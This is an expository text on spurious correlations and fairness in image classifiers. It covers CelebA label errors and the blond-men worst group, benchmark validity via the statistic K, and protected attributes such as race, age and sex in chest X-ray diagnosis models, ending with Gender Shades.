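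Lingenfelter and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the pictures have one or more wrong labels. A low error rate per label could produce this figure, because each picture has forty labels. If each label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 33% of the pictures would have at least one error. Lingenfelter and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform poorly on many of the attributes because of poor labelling, and that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for tasks with a rare class.

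The labellers may also have judged men's and women's hair by different standards. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) checked for this in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* by inspecting pictures. They found a double standard for the Young label, since some men labelled young looked older than women labelled not young. The labelling of blond hair seemed reasonably consistent and independent of gender. They did not measure error rates, so they could have missed a small difference.

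### The effect on blond men

Because blond men are so rare, a low error rate in a larger group can add many mislabelled pictures to the blond male group. The table shows how many errors there would be if half a percent of each group were mislabelled.

| Error | Training | Test | Effect on a perfect hair classifier's score for "blond men" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman marked male | 115 | 12 | None |
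| Non-blond man marked blond | 336 | 38 | Lowers it |
| Blond man marked non-blond | 7 | 1 | None |

In the first case, about 8% of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set would be women. Their hair labels would still be right, so these errors would not limit worst-group accuracy. They would probably raise it, since networks recognise blond women more easily. If 8% of the test group were women and a network recognised 81% of them as blond, a score of 41% for the group would mean about 37% for the actual men. Such errors would therefore hide part of the accuracy gap between men and women.

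The number of women among the "blond men" could be much larger. If 4.2% of the people marked male are women, and these women are blond as often as other women, then half of the "blond men" would be women. That estimate is probably far too high, because women whom the labellers took for men are unlikely to be typical. None of these audits checked the "blond men" separately.

#### The ceiling on accuracy

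Errors in the hair label limit worst-group accuracy. If the 180 test images labelled as blond men included the 38 errors in the table, a perfect hair classifier would score only 79% on that group.

The actual number of such errors is probably lower. In the best result so far, 90.5%, a network matched the labels on 163 of the 180 pictures. If the errors can't be predicted from the picture, at most about 17 of the labels are wrong. An error rate of only 0.2% among non-blond men would produce that many.

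A network can learn labelling errors that follow a pattern. Wu and colleagues showed this with CelebA's label for a slightly open mouth, which was wrong for about a fifth of the pictures marked "no". They corrected the label across the dataset and trained one ResNet-50 on the original labels and another on the corrected ones.

| Trained on | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on corrected test labels |
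|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Corrected labels | 85.9% | 95.3% |

The first network had learned the labellers' mistakes as well as the attribute, so its score on the original labels was higher than its true accuracy. Similarly, if the labellers often called men's light brown hair blond, a network could learn to do so too, and its high score would not show that the labels were right.

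Puli and colleagues looked for label errors among the pictures that a good classifier got wrong. They trained a network on about 5,000 pictures, with equal numbers from each group, and its worst-group accuracy was 89%. They displayed 56 pictures that it had misclassified. Many showed blond people labelled non-blond, but the researchers did not count these or estimate their share of all the mistakes.

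Those errors lower accuracy on the non-blond groups, so they cannot explain mistakes on blond men. They could still affect worst-group accuracy, because all four groups may score close to 90% after balancing, so any of them could be the worst.

The duplicates and the check by Terhörst and colleagues both suggest an accuracy ceiling of roughly 93% or 94% for blond pictures in general. The best results for blond men are only a few points lower, a difference within the sampling error for 180 pictures. The ceiling for blond men may be lower, because non-blond men outnumber them so heavily. Asking several people to relabel the 180 test pictures would be an easy way to find out.

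### Three tests of a benchmark

Even with perfect labels, the hair-colour task might be a poor guide to which remedies work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined results from SubpopBench, a comparison of 22 methods, and found that benchmarks often give conflicting results. A method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only mildly correlated with its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

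Methods' results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with their results on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or water. For example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. A method chosen for its results on one benchmark could therefore do badly on another.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

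1. **Ordinary training fails on some groups.** They measure how much an ordinary network's accuracy varies between groups.
2. **The benchmark separates the methods.** They measure how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks that pose the same kind of difficulty should rank methods in much the same way, and agreement should fall as the difficulties diverge.

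#### The statistic K

The third test needs a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Mutual information, a common measure, measures how much information the bias attribute gives about the target, but it depends only on the labels. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise would not change the mutual information, although a network could no longer use the background.

Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks. One has ordinary training, while the other uses reweighting, so that every group counts equally. They define

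K = log [P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, ordinary network)]

where X and Y are the pictures and labels of the worst group in the test set. For a single picture of a blond man, if the ordinary network gives "blond" a probability of 8% and the reweighted one gives it 80%, K is ln 10, or about 2.3. A K near zero means that reweighting barely helps, so the spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty.

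In tests on altered datasets, K rose as the correlation became stronger and fell as the researchers added noise to the background. Group DRO gave almost the same values as reweighting.

| Benchmark | K | Variation between groups | Variation between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
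| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The two variation columns give standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. CelebA passes all three tests, and ImageNetBG fails all three.

CelebA's result on the third test provides limited reassurance, because there is no similar benchmark for CelebA to agree with. The nearest has a K of 1.35. The test shows only that CelebA disagrees more with benchmarks that are further away.

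#### Why K is so high for CelebA

CelebA's K is nearly twice that of Waterbirds, although its correlation is much weaker. Knowing the gender in CelebA removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about hair colour, whereas knowing the background in Waterbirds removes about 0.54 bits about bird type.

The rarity of blond hair may be part of the explanation, because reweighting, like group DRO, corrects for it as well as for the link with gender. Under the normally distributed hair scores used earlier, K would be about 1.3, and balancing the hair classes alone would produce about 0.8 of that. A high K therefore does not show that gender causes most of the difficulty. Overconfidence could also raise K, because an overconfident network gives a very low probability to the labels of the blond men it misclassifies.

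#### Choosing a remedy for a new dataset

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trial, this gave the best worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets. For CelebA, the closest benchmark was CheXpert, and the method that did best there reached 87.4% on CelebA. Group DRO, which had the best average across all benchmarks, reached 87.2%, a difference smaller than the effect of classifying one more picture of a blond man correctly.

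Bell and colleagues also tried the approach on Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. Earlier studies had found that image classifiers perform worse on pictures from outside the West. K was low for this dataset, and choosing a method by the closest benchmark raised worst-group accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. They question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce regional disparities. Objects may look different in different places, in which case a classifier needs more varied examples, and removing a shortcut would not help much.

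### Objections to the "Male" label

Although CelebA passes their tests, Bell and colleagues say researchers should not use it as a benchmark. They object that the task ties hair colour to a binary gender attribute that an outsider assigned, which they believe reinforces ideas about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They cite Keyes's 2018 paper *The Misgendering Machines*, on the consequences of automatic gender recognition for trans people, and the study by Denton and colleagues, who declined to edit the Male attribute when testing a smile detector.

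Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that CelebA's "Male" label could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression, none of which is binary. They assume it means perceived gender expression, since the labellers saw only the pictures.

The hair-colour benchmark can therefore compare only people whom the labellers saw as men with people whom they saw as women. A non-binary person still falls into one of these two categories. If a classifier did badly on people whose appearance fits neither category, the four group accuracies would not show it.

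The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes some of CelebA's other labels as highly subjective, such as Attractive and Big Nose, and others as potentially offensive, such as Double Chin. Park and He found that CelebA's labellers gave the Attractive label to women more often than to men, but that features associated with age and masculinity lowered a woman's chances of receiving it much more than a man's. Models trained to predict the label reproduced some of these patterns.

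The hair-colour task avoids part of this problem. Its classifier outputs only "blond" or "not blond", so it doesn't raise the worry about building a gender classifier. Researchers use the Male label to check which groups the classifier gets wrong. The benchmark is still open to the objection that it treats gender as two categories visible from outside.

### Why researchers still use CelebA

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged these problems but used the labels unchanged. They needed a dataset labelled for both the target attributes and gender expression, and they followed the convention of earlier work. They wanted to make classifiers less dependent on gender, which is difficult to test without some record of it.

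Another incentive to use CelebA is that it allows comparison with earlier results. A method tested only on a new dataset would have no published results to compare with until somebody reran the older methods on it. Serianni and colleagues list CelebA's flaws but also describe it as one of the most widely used benchmarks for debiasing. Even Bell and colleagues included it in their analysis.

Researchers have continued to use CelebA despite the 2024 objection. In 2026, Delzer and Bender used it to compare remedies, Jung and colleagues used it to test edited faces, and *HSFM* and the study of whitening reported worst-group accuracy on it.

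### Possible replacements

Researchers who only want to compare remedies can avoid pictures of people. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which has the same K as the original and passes their tests. But a pasted background is a simpler cue than a person's appearance, and Waterbirds also has label errors. CheXpert's K is closer to CelebA's, and the dataset comes from a practical task. Its bias attributes are the patient's race and gender.

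*MAAD-Face* offers better face labels. It covers 3.3 million pictures of about 9,100 people, and its three evaluators agreed with all 100 of the blond and non-blond labels they checked. Most of the hair labels, however, come from a CelebA-trained classifier that left a label blank when its confidence was low. If its confidence was lower for blond men, the dataset may lack labels for the pictures needed to test for gender bias. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their labels may depend on the situations in which the classifier was confident. The gender label is still binary and assigned from appearance.

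Wu and colleagues recommend that datasets report how accurate their labels are and allow a third value for attributes that are not visible. For hair colour, this would separate people whose hair is hidden by a hat from people with dark hair. Park and He suggest using self-identified gender, which would require asking the people in the pictures instead of collecting photographs of celebrities from the web. This would answer the objection about outsiders' judgements, but a network responds to what is visible, so a study of why it makes errors would still need descriptions of appearance, such as hair length and makeup.

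## Protected attributes in medical and other practical image systems

Gender can distort a network's predictions of hair colour only if the network detects gender, learns that it is informative about the label and uses it to make predictions. Researchers have looked for the same mechanism in networks that diagnose disease, mostly from chest X-rays, where a wrong diagnosis can delay treatment.

In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that AI models reading chest X-rays wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

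### Reading race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or white). They measured success by AUC, which for Black patients is the chance that the network gives a random Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a random patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

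Models predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on three large datasets, and 0.91 to 0.98 when the test images came from a different dataset. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that three experienced radiologists did only slightly better than guessing when they judged race from 480 chest X-rays.

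Gichoya and colleagues could not determine which image features the networks used to identify a patient's race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference. The networks could usually identify race from one-ninth of the picture, and they even succeeded on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

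Other results are weaker. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of 0.75, and Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had reached only 0.66 on a smaller dataset in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020). *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly, apparently through other patient characteristics. Technical differences in how hospitals take X-rays may also matter. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis bias.

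### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network *encodes* race if its internal features contain enough information to predict it. It *uses* race if that information affects its diagnosis. Suppose a network has two features, where d is a sign of disease and r a sign of race:

first feature = d + r

second feature = d − r

Suppose a model computes two features from a medical image, d + r and d − r, where d represents disease and r represents race. A diagnosis based on their sum, 2d, ignores race, but somebody else could still read race from the same features by subtracting the second from the first, which gives 2r.

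The usual test for whether a disease network encodes race is to freeze the trained network and replace its last layer with a new one that predicts race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the 2022 study, obtained an AUC of 0.86 this way. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on networks with different training histories.

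| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet it scored as well as the disease networks. A high score therefore does not prove that a network uses race for diagnosis, although a network that does use it must score highly.

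#### Age as a third attribute

Glocker and colleagues then examined the disparities themselves. Their networks predicted 14 labels, including "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. Among patients in the CheXpert dataset whose X-rays did show disease, the network wrongly gave this label to 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the rates were 25% and 19%.

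Black patients in these datasets were younger on average, and the networks tended to associate younger patients with "no finding". The researchers therefore drew new test samples in which the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease rates. The gap disappeared on CheXpert and shrank to about a point on MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that much of the original disparity came from differences between the patients, just as hair length may explain some of the errors on blond men.

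A gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. On the adjusted CheXpert sample, the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients, and raised fewer false alarms for Black patients (18% compared with 21%). A network that used race could produce this pattern. Effusion was rarer among Black patients in the training data, so the network would start from a lower estimate for them, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but in their statistical tests race was associated with the output for effusion. Differences in other illnesses or in label quality could also contribute to the gap.

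### Changing what the network encodes

A stronger test changes how much a network knows about an attribute and measures whether its errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, added a second output that predicts age. The shared part of the network then learned from

(gradient of the disease loss) + λ × (gradient of the age loss)

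A positive λ makes the features more informative about age, and a negative λ makes them less so. The researchers trained 125 networks with different values of λ and random starting points. If age is a shortcut, networks that encode less information about it should have more equal error rates across ages.

As in the experiments with artificial correlations, they also changed the data, leaving out selected patients to make one training set in which age and effusion were almost unrelated and another in which they were strongly related. The last column below gives the rank correlation between a network's error in predicting age and the inequality of its diagnoses. A negative value means that networks that were worse at predicting age tended to be fairer.

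| Task and data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | Almost none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Effusion, strengthened link | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion results are good evidence that a correlation in the training data can cause a network to rely on age. They also show why the age information a network encodes is a poor measure of how much it uses age. The networks compared could predict age about equally well, with an average error of roughly nine years. Yet among patients with the same true diagnosis, the odds of a positive prediction changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% per decade after training with a strengthened link between age and effusion.

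Brown and colleagues also found that networks that detect an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded more information about race were less fair, and some of the fairer ones were as accurate as the original network.

For acne, they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unequal results, even though the network encoded age, which was strongly linked to acne. This conclusion is less secure, because the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

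### Whether corrections work at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the link between encoding protected attributes and fairness on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods and many settings, then tested them on X-rays from five other datasets. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a network missed disease.

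With ordinary training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 points. Networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age when predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race when predicting effusion and 0.59 for sex when predicting a collapsed lung. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding was uninformative when they compared networks trained on different data. Within one dataset and task, a network that encodes more of an attribute may also use more of it, although some other effect of the training settings could increase both.

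Several remedies worked well on new patients from the original hospital. With ordinary training, the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO, and a method that trains the network to remove group information from its features, closed this gap with little loss in AUC. But fairer networks often gave less accurate probabilities for some groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equal error rates can lead to levelling down.

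The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three. For example, a network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost equal false "no finding" rates for women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a 3.2-point gap.

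On average across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, networks that encoded the least about the attribute were fairer elsewhere than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. A correlation between race and disease at one hospital may not exist at the next, and a network with less information about race is less likely to rely on it. A hospital would still have to test the network on its own patients.

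### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models that learn from written reports instead of diagnostic labels still have this problem. In the 2025 study that tested radiologists' ability to judge race, Yang, Liu and colleagues also examined CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and the accompanying reports. It diagnosed several conditions about as accurately as radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and adults under 40.

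The choice of metric affects which models seem fair. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, from October 2025, audited nine models that scored the severity of COVID-19 in 814 patients. Only the winning model agreed with radiologists to a similar degree in every group. The runner-up failed that test but passed two others, which compared error rates.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the encoding and use of patient characteristics separately on 230,697 X-rays. They took features from existing models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient's race, sex or illnesses. They then trained a new linear classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUC fell.

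| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to detect than sex or race but contributed much more to diagnosis. An attribute's contribution depended mostly on how strongly it was associated with the condition being diagnosed. Removing race also barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because the conditions differ in frequency and appearance between groups.

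These results do not rule out the CelebA mechanism. A small change in overall performance can hide a large effect on a rare group, as it did for blond men in the earlier calculation with fixed hair scores. AUC within a group can also fail to show such an effect, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the group's members. If a hair classifier lowered every man's "blond" score by the same amount, it would miss more blond men, but the AUC among men would stay the same. A test for this kind of error has to compare missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold, before and after removal.

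The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from April 2026, compared 13 other detection methods and found that three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none.

### What observational studies cannot show about cause

Most of these studies compare existing patients, so they can show that errors differ by race but not that race caused the difference. Kim and colleagues make this point about their own results. A classifier may depend on the part of the features that predicts race because that part also contains signs of disease.

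On CelebA, researchers could edit a person's apparent gender and check whether the predicted hair colour changed. Nobody can yet do this reliably for race in an X-ray, because nobody knows which features to edit. An editing program might also change signs of disease, and a radiologist could not tell whether the new image showed the intended race.

The diagnoses used as labels are another problem. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a network can learn the same mistake and appear accurate. Drawing a more balanced sample does not correct the labels. Glocker and colleagues say that correcting them would require carefully re-examining the images.

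Experiments that change the training data, like those of Brown and colleagues, give better evidence about the network because they show whether a correlation between age and disease affects its errors. They do not explain why the correlation exists in the hospital's records. The correlation might reflect biology, living conditions, access to care or the choice of whom to X-ray.

### When an attribute is medically relevant

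The source of a correlation matters because ignoring a protected attribute can harm patients. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A diagnosis that ignores these differences may be less accurate.

Suppose a cancer affects 1% of the women and 0.01% of the men a clinic examines, and a scan shows a pattern that is 1,000 times more likely with the cancer than without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cancer is about 91% for a woman and 9% for a man. A classifier that ignored sex and was trained on equal numbers of women and men from this clinic would estimate 84% for both. It would greatly overstate the man's risk and could lead to unnecessary treatment.

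A network may also make the opposite error, giving so much weight to sex that it dismisses clear signs of breast cancer in men. Men with breast cancer, like blond men in CelebA, are rare and conflict with the usual pattern. Brown and colleagues therefore call the use of an attribute a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

Hair colour is usually visible in a photo, so a classifier should rarely need gender to identify it. A medical scan often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and the patient's sex or age can reduce that uncertainty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease.

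Race is harder to justify as a clue to disease than sex is in breast cancer. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. It may be linked to disease through income or living conditions, and these links can change with place and time. Where possible, a model could use the more direct cause instead of race.

### Gender in everyday photographs

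Balancing the ages in the training data made the effusion networks fairer, but balancing may not be enough for everyday photographs, which contain many more cues. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) tested models that recognise objects and activities. Even when every label appeared equally often with men and women in training, the models' predictions revealed a person's gender more accurately than the true labels did, which is the *leakage* described earlier.

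An invented example shows how a model's predictions can reveal gender. A dataset has 200 women and 200 men, and half of each are cooking, so the true cooking labels don't help predict gender. But most of the women who are not cooking are standing in kitchens, and some of the men who are cooking are outdoors. A model that relies on kitchens wrongly labels 30 women as cooking and misses 30 men who are cooking, so it predicts cooking for 130 women and 70 men. Guessing "woman" whenever the model predicts cooking, and "man" otherwise, is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% using the true labels.

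The model in this example does not need to detect gender. Balancing the labels removed the link between gender and cooking but left the link between gender and kitchens. Leakage therefore shows that predictions depend on something related to gender, but it does not show that the network recognises gender.

### Gender Shades

Unequal accuracy can also arise without any correlation between the protected attribute and the target. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

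Here the target was gender and the protected attribute was skin type. If the share of women in the training data were the same among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, skin type would not help the network predict gender. The network could still do badly on darker-skinned faces because it had seen too few of them. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing face benchmark and 86.2% of another. They did not have the companies' training data, so they could not establish the cause directly.

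A shortage of examples and a spurious correlation call for different remedies. If a dataset has too few darker-skinned faces, the obvious step is to collect more of them. The same may be true of the household objects in Dollar Street, where K was low.

A shortcut may still have played a part. Later experiments with artificial faces by Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that gender classifiers may treat long hair as a sign that someone is a woman. If so, the misleading correlation was between hair length and gender, and it would have harmed darker-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs because more of them had short hair.

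The three companies quickly reduced the disparity. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on the same group.
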